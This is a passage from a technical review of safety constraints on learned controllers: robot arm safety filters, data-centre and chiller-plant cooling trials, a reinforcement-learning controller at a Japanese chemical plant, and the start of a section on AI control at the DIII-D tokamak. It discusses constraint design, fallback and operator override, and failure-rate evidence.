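Sometimes no acceleration satisfies all the constraints, for instance after a sensor delay or when someone suddenly blocks the path. The second controller then brakes as hard as the motors allow. If the arm leaves its permitted band around the path during this stop, the controller temporarily widens the band to include the arm. The arm does not continue along the path until it is back inside the normal limits, and until then the widened band can only shrink.

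As a separate fallback, the controller repeats the previous command when the solver does not finish within its two milliseconds. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, which at 500 cycles a second would be about once every eight minutes. One missed cycle makes little difference, since an arm and a person closing at 3 m/s get only 6 mm nearer in that time. Several in a row would be more serious, because the repeated command might be an acceleration towards the person.

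### Sudden movements and camera errors

Parma and colleagues also tested the controllers on a real UR10e, a ceiling-mounted industrial arm. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar-camera sensor also measured the person's position. The second controller kept its advantage on the real arm, with a mean path error of 1.13 cm compared with 2.32 cm for the plain filter.

The barrier function h did not always stay positive. At some moments, the predicted minimum distance was below 0.25 m while the arm was still moving towards the person, which Parma and colleagues call potentially hazardous. They explain that h fell faster than the arm could respond, because the arm needs time to reverse. At those moments, the arm was braking or starting to evade, and it often moved away shortly afterwards.

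The earlier example shows how this can happen. The arm approaches at 1 m/s, the person stands 1 m away, and h is +0.40 m. If the person accelerates towards the arm at 3 m/s², they reach walking speed in about half a second. The predicted minimum distance drops to 0.20 m and h to −0.05 m, even if the arm begins stopping immediately. At the 0.56 m/s that the ordinary formula allows, the same movement would still leave them 0.64 m apart when the arm stopped.

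The predictive filter permits more speed because it allows for fewer of the movements a person might make. Its set of accepted states is not control invariant against someone who can change their acceleration freely. The safety proof covers only people whose acceleration stays constant during a stop, although Parma and colleagues conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety. The clearance C has to cover all other cases, and they suggest increasing it when the estimates are uncertain.

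The ordinary formula is also limited by its assumption that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. A person running at 2.5 m/s from 1 m away would reach the arm just before it stopped. The arm would have slowed to about 0.09 m/s by then, so most of the impact would come from the runner's speed.

Camera errors also reduce this clearance. If the camera overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the arm may stop with 15 cm to spare instead of 25. An extra delay of 0.1 seconds reduces the clearance by 16 cm when someone is walking towards the arm. Acceleration is especially difficult to measure. At 30 frames a second, an error of 1 cm in a single frame produces a false acceleration of at least 9 m/s² if the software calculates acceleration from three successive positions without smoothing. Smoothing reduces such errors but delays detection of real movement.

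The calculation leaves out anyone the camera fails to detect. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions that reflections and dust in factories can disrupt a robot's perception. A second sensor helps only if it still works in the conditions that make the camera fail.

ISO 10218 also sets reliability levels for safety functions in real installations. Parma and colleagues note that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people, but their own controller was a research program running on a desktop processor. The trials tested how the calculation behaves with real measurements, but they lasted only a few hours, too short to establish how often such equipment would fail dangerously over years of use.

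### A learned controller behind the constraint

The arm in these tests followed a programmed path, and a conventional optimiser computed its commands. An automatic search program tuned several settings, but no part of the controller learned a rule for choosing actions from states. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the constraint but not about how a learned controller would perform near people.

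An engineer could apply the same constraint to a learned controller just by replacing the path-following command that the plain filter receives with the learned controller's output. But the task results might not carry over, because a learned controller may perform poorly when the filter holds the arm back or pushes it into positions that were rare in training.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a similar arrangement with a *vision-language-action* model, a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter represented the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and kept them out of a region around a moving hazard. In simulation, it reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share of runs in which the robot finished its task without a collision from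 29.35% to 50.43%. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

The filter clearly helped, and the model did not need retraining. However, the tests were not run against ISO 10218, and one collision in every four simulated runs would be unacceptable if the hazard were a person.

Agarwal's timing figures show why the filter should run separately from the learned model. Even after optimisation, each call to the model took 177 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 28 cm. The filter's calculation nearly always finished within 2.2 milliseconds, in which the same person covers less than half a centimetre. Many such models also output commands in batches, and *VLPSA* (2026) points out that a safety mechanism that checks only whole batches responds slowly to obstacles entering the workspace.

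### Protective zones from observed positions

Many factories use a simpler arrangement than a barrier function. A laser scanner monitors a fixed *protective field* on the floor, and the robot stops when anyone enters it. When someone is in the surrounding *warning field*, the robot slows as they come closer. Integrators usually size the protective field for a worst case, without data on where people walk.

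Bajrami and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer institute in Stuttgart, used such data to choose the field in two working factory cells. A depth camera recorded people's positions on the floor over several production shifts, and software distinguished people working at the cell from those passing by. The software then replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields and counted how many stops each would have caused.

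A larger field permits a faster robot but causes more stops, especially near a busy aisle. A smaller one causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The software recommends the field with the lowest expected loss of working time:

loss = (cost of a stop × stop rate) + (cost of slow running × fraction of speed lost)

In one cell, it proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. With the parameters from Parma's experiment, this would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s. If the robot normally spends 15 minutes of every hour at top speed, those movements would take about four minutes longer. If the shorter distance avoided 40 ten-second stops an hour, it would save almost seven minutes, so the robot would do more work per hour despite moving more slowly.

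Bajrami and colleagues measured an average productivity gain of 9% across the two cells. They describe the result as indicative because it comes from only two companies. No comparison cell kept its old field, so other changes during the test period could also have contributed.

The method assumes that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic. A new storage rack or a different shift pattern could make the chosen field a poor one. People may also change their routes because of the new field, for example by walking closer to a robot that no longer stops when they pass. The replay cannot predict this, because everyone in the recording was responding to the old field.

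A wrong forecast should reduce production but still leave people protected, because every candidate field has to satisfy the distance formula for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, however rarely that happens. Shrinking the field without adjusting the robot would be dangerous. In the example above, an arm still moving at 1.21 m/s with a 1.435 m field could reach the person before it stopped.

The camera only produces a proposal, which a safety engineer reviews and puts through the normal acceptance procedure. The laser scanner continues to provide the protection, so a tracking error can lead to a bad recommendation but cannot by itself cause the robot to fail to detect someone. The participating companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

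This human approval also slows adoption. Bajrami and colleagues found no further companies willing to take part, partly because of data protection concerns and partly because any change to an accepted field requires a new risk assessment. They cite a German survey in which 66% of respondents expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. They suggest using the method at the planning stage, before a company has an accepted configuration that would need reassessing.

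### Tools and robots outside the formula

The distance calculation needs to include whatever the robot is holding. If an arm picks up a 30 cm rod and the software still checks only points on the arm, the rod can extend across the entire 25 cm clearance. *VLPSA* extends its safety conditions to held objects for this reason.

Tools matter even more when the robot may touch people. A force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg, produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre on a 5 cm² pad and 1,000 on a 0.05 cm² screwdriver tip. A speed that is harmless with a padded gripper can therefore cause a serious injury with a sharp tool. The 2025 edition adds a list of tool-specific hazards, according to Hartmann and colleagues. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The standard does not cover the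 dangers of handling molten metal or acids.

The standard also excludes household robots, service robots in public places, and hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access to a site. Part 2 does not cover hazards from the movement of arms mounted on mobile platforms. A robot that learns to do housework may use the same formula, but following ISO 10218 would not establish that it is safe in a home, where a child might run at it or lie on the floor.

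Committees are working on some of these gaps. ISO has a working draft for industrial mobile robots and a committee draft for robots that actively keep their balance, on legs or wheels. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and that the existing standard for service robots does not apply in industry. China's draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid-robot standards by 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

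Changing the parameters of the distance formula is not enough to adapt it to a robot that balances on two legs, because the formula treats a stopped robot as safe. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor or ceiling, but a walking robot that stops mid-step may fall over. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit someone up to 1.7 m away when it falls, which is further than the protective distance that Bajrami and colleagues proposed for their factory cell.

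## A field trial in building cooling: 83 constraints written with site staff

A robot integrator can take much of the safe action set from a standard, but most limits in a cooling plant depend on the site's own equipment and on what its occupants will tolerate. The people who run the plant therefore have to help write them. The best-documented example is a trial that DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Google and Trane (a supplier of building management systems) published in 2022. It built on a system Google had already introduced in its own data centres.

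### Google's data centres in 2018

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes why Google gave its cooling system direct control. The 2016 system only recommended settings, which operators applied by hand. The operators found some of the advice useful but said it took too much effort to carry out, so the 2018 system sent commands straight to the plant.

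Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperatures. It then picked the actions that would use the least energy while meeting constraints written by the data centre's operators. The local control system checked those actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. A fault in the cloud program could therefore reach the equipment only if the local check also missed it, but having two sets of constraints gave no extra protection against a danger that nobody had thought of.

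This double check was one of eight safeguards. The program also discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, and it communicated constantly with the plant. Google monitored it continuously for violations. If it broke a constraint, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, and the site's ordinary rules were available as a backup. Operators could override the program or switch it off at any time.

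Google also limited the program to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao explain the layers of protection but don't publish the constraints or say how often each safeguard acted.

### Twelve settings in a chiller plant

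*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the later trial in far more detail. The trial covered a plant that cools several university buildings and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, chilled water is pumped to the rooms and returns warm. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, then moves the heat into a separate loop of condenser water, and cooling towers release it outdoors.

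Every five minutes, the learned controller received 50 measurements and chose values for twelve settings. At one site, these had the following ranges.

| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature, one setting for each of three chillers | 40–52°F |
| Chillers running with compressors | 0–3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
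| Condenser-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Chillers used for free cooling (without compressors) | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F |

The ranges in the table are only the outer limits. Further rules determined which combinations the controller could use. In all, it had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The team could guarantee the 59 action constraints because a program can compare a setpoint with a limit before sending it. The team could only predict whether an action would satisfy the other 24. For example, whether the supply water stays below 45°F for the next quarter of an hour also depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs. The sites tolerated small violations of these 24 constraints.

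### How the controller chose an action

The controller went through four steps every five minutes.

1. It generated combinations of settings that met all the action constraints. With four values for each of the seven continuous settings, the ranges in the table allow about seven million combinations. The program applied the constraints to one setting at a time, which removed most combinations early, and kept at most about 100,000. Most candidates were close to the previous action, with a few larger changes among them.
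2. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading.
3. The program discarded a candidate if the average prediction plus an uncertainty margin broke a limit. The margin was one standard deviation of the ten predictions.
4. It chose among the remaining candidates, usually taking the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a similar margin for uncertainty.

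Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F and the networks make these predictions for three candidates:

| Candidate | Average predicted peak | Standard deviation | Value tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2°F | 0.3°F | 44.5°F | kept |
| B | 44.6°F | 0.6°F | 45.2°F | discarded |
| C | 44.9°F | 0.1°F | 45.0°F | kept |

If the predicted power is 400 kW for A, with a standard deviation of 10, and 395 kW for C, with a standard deviation of 20, the program adds the standard deviation to each prediction as a margin, compares 410 with 415, and picks A. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it explored instead, subtracting the margin, which favours uncertain candidates such as C, and choosing partly at random. Exploratory actions still had to pass the third step.

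The margin measures only how much the ten networks disagree, so it can be small even when all ten are wrong. They learned from the same records, and a gap in those records could mislead them all in the same way. Searching 100,000 candidates makes this worse because the candidates predicted to use the least energy often lie near a limit. Those that wrongly pass are the ones whose effects the networks underestimate.

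An early version had a more basic fault. Trane's rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on its records learned to predict from the other measurements and largely ignored the actions. A filter built on such a network is useless because every candidate action gets nearly the same prediction, so they all pass or fail together. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time, for example moving a chiller's setpoint half a degree from 42°F, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. The usual accuracy scores had not revealed it. To fix it, the team chose the inputs for each prediction more carefully and trained only on the learned controller's records, although they had about ten times as many from Trane's.

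The 15-minute forecast was also too short for deciding how many chillers to run. To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. If the controller turned off a chiller at 9:00 and the building needed it again at 9:45, the building might have to wait until 11:00, even though the 9:00 forecast had shown no problem. The team therefore made this decision with separate rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, instead of using the networks.

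For the other settings, the method does not ensure that an action permitted now will leave another permitted action five minutes later. The induction proof behind the earlier safety filters therefore does not apply, even if every 15-minute prediction is correct. The plant relied on Trane's controller to take over when the search found no permitted action.

### Writing and revising the rules

The list of constraints came from long discussions with Trane and the facility managers, and from the team's earlier experience. Managers could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every unacceptable one beforehand. They had never needed to express their knowledge this way. A conventional program might always start a second pump with the second chiller, so nobody has to write down that two chillers must not share one pump. A search through 100,000 combinations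 needs that rule in writing, because it may otherwise select one pump for two chillers if that saves energy.

Some rules were complicated even once someone had put them into words. Luo and colleagues give this example:

t₁ ≤ min{ h₃, 3 + max[ h₁, min( l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂) ) ] }

Here t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values chosen by managers. Suppose t₁ is the supply-water temperature and o₁ the outdoor temperature, with l₁ = 50, h₁ = 44, l₂ = 60, h₂ = 80 and h₃ = 52. The water-temperature limit is then 52°F when it is 60°F outside, 50°F at 70°F and 47°F at 80°F. If a manager lowers h₁ from 44 to 42, the limit at 80°F drops to 45°F, and some actions that were acceptable before no longer are.

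Rules that are each sensible can also conflict. For example, a site might have three rules: each running chiller needs at least 1,200 gallons of condenser water per minute, one pump may supply at most 2,000, and only one pump may run in mild weather. Two chillers running on a mild day would need 2,400 gallons per minute, so no action would satisfy all three rules. Luo and colleagues found real conflicts like this when the controller failed to produce any action. They identified the rules responsible and worked with Trane to correct them.

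They found a different fault by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, Trane's controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The team and Trane relaxed those constraints. The record of Trane's controller is reasonable evidence for relaxing a constraint, but only under similar conditions. For example, a low water flow that is harmless with one chiller running may be harmful with three.

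Both methods reveal when an action set is too small. A missing rule is harder to find because the search still returns an action and nothing looks wrong. Someone has to notice that the action is unusual and understand why it is dangerous. The team reviewed the controller's decisions, and either company could stop the controller if its choices seemed worrying, but these checks only work if people recognise the problem in time.

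Even a correct rule can fail if its sensor data is wrong. While preparing the sites, the team found stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. If a rule caps the water at 45°F but the sensor reports in Celsius, the rule won't take effect when the water passes 45°F, because the sensor will read about 7.

### Modes, fouling and drift

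The available actions changed with the weather. Mechanical cooling uses the chillers' compressors, but when it is cold enough outside, some plants can switch to free cooling, which chills the water without compressors. Each mode has its own actions and constraints, and the learned controller decided when to switch. It always chose values for all twelve settings, and those that did not apply to the current mode had no effect, which is a simple form of masking.

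Equipment changed more slowly. Mineral scale, dirt and corrosion build up in a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and reduce its capacity. The 59 action constraints may stay the same, but fewer of the actions they allow will keep the water cold enough. Cleaning the chiller restores its capacity at once. The team retrained the networks every day so the predictions would follow such changes. But each day added only about 300 records, compared with about 10,000 in a month of training data, so old measurements can outweigh new ones for some time after a sudden change such as a cleaning, as with the cart's worn brakes.

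In the trial, the learned controller compensated for sensor drift. Each chiller used its own sensor to bring the water leaving it to the setpoint, but the plant's limit required a separate sensor on the main supply pipe to read no more than 45°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a pipe reading of 43°F. This was colder than necessary and used more energy. The controller chose a setpoint of 47°F instead, which produced a pipe reading of 45°F, just within the limit.

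A rule capping the setpoint at 45°F would have blocked this action and wasted energy. The networks had learned the difference between the sensors from data, so their filter could allow it. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the action did satisfy the constraint as written. But if the sensor on the pipe read 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and the buildings received warmer water than the managers intended. The energy savings would look the same whichever sensor was wrong, so someone would have to check the water with a third thermometer.

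Recalibration could also turn a safe setpoint into an unsafe one. The team's data contain a large jump after someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. If a technician removed the 2°F difference overnight, a setpoint of 47°F the next morning would bring the pipe sensor to 47°F, two degrees over the limit. The networks might detect the change from current readings, or they might need retraining first, in which case the learned set would be less accurate until then.

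### Handing control back

Trane's controller ran the plant by default. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept commands from the learned controller. Even then, the building management system checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

Control returned to Trane's program automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting rules. Staff at either company could also switch the learned controller off. AI control resumed only when someone at Trane flipped the switch again.

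Daily retraining did not follow the same principle, because new predictions could make the filter stricter or more permissive without anyone editing a constraint. As its main safeguard, the team tested whether the networks responded correctly to changes in the settings and used the overall score to decide whether to deploy a new model.

### Three months of alternating days

The two controllers ran the plant at each site on alternate days for three months. The published results for one site cover 19 July to 1 November 2021. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover, because the previous controller's actions could still affect energy use. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, then averaged the differences, weighting each combination of temperature and load by how often it occurred.

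The learned controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, because both controllers operated the same plant in the same season. The engineers had also tuned Trane's controller before the trial, which made it a demanding baseline. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to capacity, so the learned controller had fewer options. It saved energy partly by making the condenser water colder than Trane's controller did, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers.

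Both controllers met the 24 constraints on sensor readings most of the time, at similar rates. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team later revised these limits with Trane. The learned controller saved energy without obviously exceeding the limits more often than the system it replaced. However, the violation rate does not measure severity. Water that is one degree too warm for an hour raises the rate more than water that is ten degrees too warm for five minutes, although the second may be worse.

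The trial also cannot separate the effects of the uncertainty margin, the chiller rules and the revised constraints. To test the system without one of them, the team would have had to run another version long enough to cover a range of weather and loads, and it did not have time.

### Systems published since 2022

Later systems differ in how strictly they enforce their limits. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an airflow controller that learns in a simulator, because learning on live equipment could breach service requirements or cause unsafe temperatures.

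Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on past operating records and tested it in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into two server rooms. The main limit, 25°C in the aisles that supply air to the servers, followed industry practice. The team consulted on-site engineers about another limit, on the air leaving each unit.

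Unlike the Trane system, which discarded actions predicted to break a limit, this one included the limits in the reward as penalties. For each aisle sensor reading T, the penalty was proportional to ln(1 + e^(T − 25)), which is 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. This discouraged high temperatures but did not forbid any command. The data centre's operator set a firmer limit by deciding how many cooling units the program could control. It began with 4 per room, and the operator allowed 6 and then all 10 or 11 after seeing good results.

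Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14–21% and no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours. The savings are for the air units and exclude the chillers that supply their cold water, although the team found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed. The aisles also stayed well below 25°C, so the trial provides little evidence of how the controller would behave close to the limit. On a small test rig with a stricter limit of 22°C, the controller again had no violations, while two other learned controllers controlled temperature poorly.

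*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports a less favourable result on one constraint. Its learned controller was more efficient than a rule-based one but let chillers fall below their minimum load more often. These violations were short and occurred when the campus needed very little cooling.

In homes, how equipment responds to a command can limit the actions a controller can take. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a learned controller for a month in an occupied house with a heat pump. Raising the thermostat too far at once would have started an inefficient electric backup heater, so the controller had to raise it in steps. The learned controller cut energy use by 22%, compared with 20% for a conventional predictive controller,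 but left the occupants slightly less comfortable.

Such trials have not yet led to general adoption in buildings. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers and judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that could give unreliable savings estimates. The demonstrations with more reliable methods averaged cost savings of 13% in commercial buildings. Data centres seem to be adopting AI faster. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), operators increasingly use it for cooling, but the savings they report may not carry over to other sites.

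### Rare failures

The Trane system ran on alternate days for three months at two sites, which gives about 90 days of operation. Even if it had no serious failures in that time, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 3.3% a day, or one failure a month. The 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre amount to 83 days and give a similar limit. To rule out more than one failure in ten years with the same confidence, a plant would have to run for about 30 years without one.

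Alternating days works well for comparing energy use, which both controllers affect every hour, but poorly for rare events. A chiller breakdown during a heatwave might happen once in the whole trial, and would then test only the controller in charge that day. The trial also took place between seasons, and engineers watched it closely for problems. They could correct a bad sensor or a faulty rule before it caused damage, but a site that later ran the same controller with less attention might miss these faults.

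Engineers can stage rare failures in a simulator. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator for cooling plants, built partly because a controller can explore so little at a live site. The researchers compared it with records from a large working plant. Such records probably contain few breakdowns, so the simulator's predictions about breakdowns are the hardest to check, and a live trial also provides the least data about them.

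## Operating records: a chemical plant and a fusion machine

A learned controller has operated two valves at a chemical plant in Japan for more than four years, compared with about 90 days in the cooling trial. At the DIII-D fusion experiment in San Diego, learned models adjust the heating and fuelling of a plasma many times a second. Both sites restrict the commands that can reach the equipment, but only the chemical plant's operators have time to step in when something looks wrong.

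### How a process plant nests its limits

Chemical engineers usually set several nested limits on an important measurement, such as a pressure or a liquid level. Within the *normal operating range*, the plant makes good product at a reasonable cost. If the measurement reaches an *alarm* limit outside that range, an operator has to act. The measurement must not pass the *safe operating limit*, because the engineers cannot rule out damage or a leak beyond it. Before the measurement reaches this limit, an interlock trips the plant by closing valves or stopping pumps.

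Take a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Suppose its engineers chose these limits for the liquid level at the bottom:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 45–55% | Normal operating range |
| 65% | An alarm calls the operator |
| 80% | Separate equipment shuts off the feed |
| 90% | Safe operating limit |

If a valve sticks and the level rises by one percentage point a minute, the operator has 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the trip then takes two minutes to stop the flow, the level peaks at 82%. If the level could rise by six points a minute, the operator would have only two and a half minutes and the level would peak at 92%, so the engineers would have to lower the trip setting to 78% or less. The gap between the trip and the safe operating limit serves the same purpose as the cart's stopping distance, and it must allow for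 the fastest rise the engineers expect. A larger feed pump could therefore make an unchanged trip setting unsafe.

A learned controller normally works inside the innermost range. The controller in the Trane trial, for example, only chose setpoints for simpler controllers. A learned controller that moves valves directly has no simpler controller below it to correct a bad command, so the plant depends more on the outer limits.

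Engineers can also limit how far the valves open and close. Suppose a rule keeps a valve between 30% and 60% open, and the level rises by 0.2 points a minute at the worst permitted opening. The rule cannot keep the level in its normal range indefinitely, but the level would take 75 minutes to rise from 50% to the alarm point, which gives the operators a good chance of noticing the problem first.

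### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. Operators used to adjust two valves on one purification column about every 15 minutes, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so that the column needed less steam.

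The plant had tried to automate this with its existing control methods, including PID control, which adjusts a valve according to the gap between a measurement and its setpoint, and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to supply setpoints to PID loops. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story by the plant's control-system supplier, attributes the difficulty partly to changes in outdoor temperature. ENEOS deliberately chose a task that these methods had not solved and did not change the loops that already worked well.

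The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, FKDPP. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it, so the controller did no exploration on the real column. Engineers then examined the controller's actions. If they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training it.

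For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the valve settings they accepted into the *distributed control system* (DCS), the network of computers that runs the plant's ordinary control loops. They would have reviewed about 17,500 recommendations if the controller made one every 15 minutes, as often as the operators used to adjust the valves. The operators acted as a safety filter. Whenever they rejected a recommendation, the column went into a different state from the one the controller would have produced, so even a long review could not fully test how the controller would behave alone.

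The controller operated the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa and JSR, which owned the plant's business at the time, jointly announced this as the first case of AI running a chemical plant autonomously for 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). Control Global reports 840 hours of operation with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The AI controlled only two valves on one column, and conventional systems continued to run most of the process.

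After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, a revised version started in April 2022. It ran for almost a year before ENEOS and Yokogawa agreed to adopt it officially, as Yokogawa (2023) announced in March. During that time, the controller handled a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock. Sakura reports that it reduced steam use and related carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with manual control. By 2026, the controller had been in use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance.

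### The limits on the valves

Rule-based limits restrict what the learned controller may do. Neither Control Global's article nor Yokogawa's customer story gives the values of these limits or explains who chose them, so it is unclear whether they are fixed ranges for each valve or change with the state of the column. The plant's staff say that the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to narrow this to about 2%. This band is a performance target, well inside any level at which the column would become dangerous.

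The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks when it introduced the learned controller. Yokogawa says in a footnote to the Korean version of the 2022 announcement that its CENTUM VP control system has interlock functions and connects to separate systems for safety trips, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas protection. Sakura's principle was that the learned controller should never be the only safety barrier.

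Operators can also switch the controller off and return to ordinary control. This fallback works because they had run the column by hand for years and the column changes slowly enough for them to take over. However, it is useful only if they feel free to use it. During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the controller. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

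Nobody stopped the run in response to those calls. That may have been the right decision, since the controller went on to work well. But a team trying to complete a record run has a reason to keep going, so "no manual takeover" partly reflects what the staff decided when operators had doubts. The calls appear in Yokogawa's customer story but not in Control Global's account of the same 35 days.

### What four years can establish

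According to Sakura, the controller has had no model-related problems in more than four years. If this means no failures at all, the calculation used for the cooling trial puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about one every 16 months. The limit from the first 35 days alone would have been one every 12 days. The longer record also covers several winters and summers, as well as restarts after maintenance, which a three-month trial would miss.

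That is good evidence of durability, but much less than a safety function needs. HSE lets designers claim a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, and establishing even that rate with the same confidence would take about 34 years of failure-free operation. The calculation also assumes that the controller stayed the same, but the staff have kept working on new versions.

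The "model-related" category may exclude some failures in which the controller played a part. If a faulty level sensor led the controller to open a valve too far, the company might record a sensor problem, even though a better controller could have noticed that the reading was implausible.

The steam saving is harder to judge than the savings in the cooling trial, where two controllers alternated every day. Neither account explains how the companies allowed for differences in weather, feedstock or production between manual and automatic operation. A 40% reduction is large enough that these differences may not fully explain it. But the baseline was manual control of a task that conventional automation had failed to handle, so the figure is weak evidence of what could be saved on columns where PID control already works well.

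### From one column to a standard function

In November 2026, Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of CENTUM, as announced in its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary, an "AI control block" calculates commands in the field control station, the same computer that runs the ordinary control loops. Operators monitor the block from their usual screens, much as they would a PID loop.

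Yokogawa previously offered the algorithm as a separate program. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) describes a small agent that exchanges data with existing control systems through OPC, a common industrial communication standard. Moving the controller into the field control station makes it easier to install, but it then shares hardware with the control loops that should take over from it. Unless the station has a backup, one fault could stop both, and the plant would then rely on its separate trip equipment.

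Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could adopt the function. The results at Yokkaichi do not guarantee similar results at those plants. Each would need a simulator of its process and limits suited to its equipment, and according to Le Fil IA, its operating company has to evaluate the trained model before using it.

A newer installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several coordinated learned controllers to remove acid gases. Yokogawa followed much the same process there. It trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated their reliability and then connected them to CENTUM VP's existing safety functions, according to Industry EMEA's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous AI control agents*. Le Fil IA reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5%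 in electricity.

### PACMAN on the DIII-D tokamak

DIII-D is a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, an electrically charged gas. It runs in short pulses called shots. According to the researcher Andy Rothstein, instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, but even a focused human operator needs seconds to respond (Hale, 2026, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*).

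Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe software called PACMAN that connects learned models to the machine. Each cycle passes through four blocks:

1. The input block collects measurements and checks them for errors.
2. The model block runs the learned models, which usually predict or classify what the plasma is doing.
3. The controller block turns those results into commands.
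4. The output block looks for conflicts, applies the final limits and sends the commands on.

A cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds, although the team chose different rates for different experiments. The paper describes five:

| Experiment | Commands it could influence | Target cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Raise plasma pressure and form regions that hold in heat | Beam and microwave power | 50 ms |
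| Avoid tearing modes, which disrupt the magnetic structure | Direction of microwave mirrors | under 10 ms |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | None directly; a separate controller used the prediction | 2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | about 5 ms |
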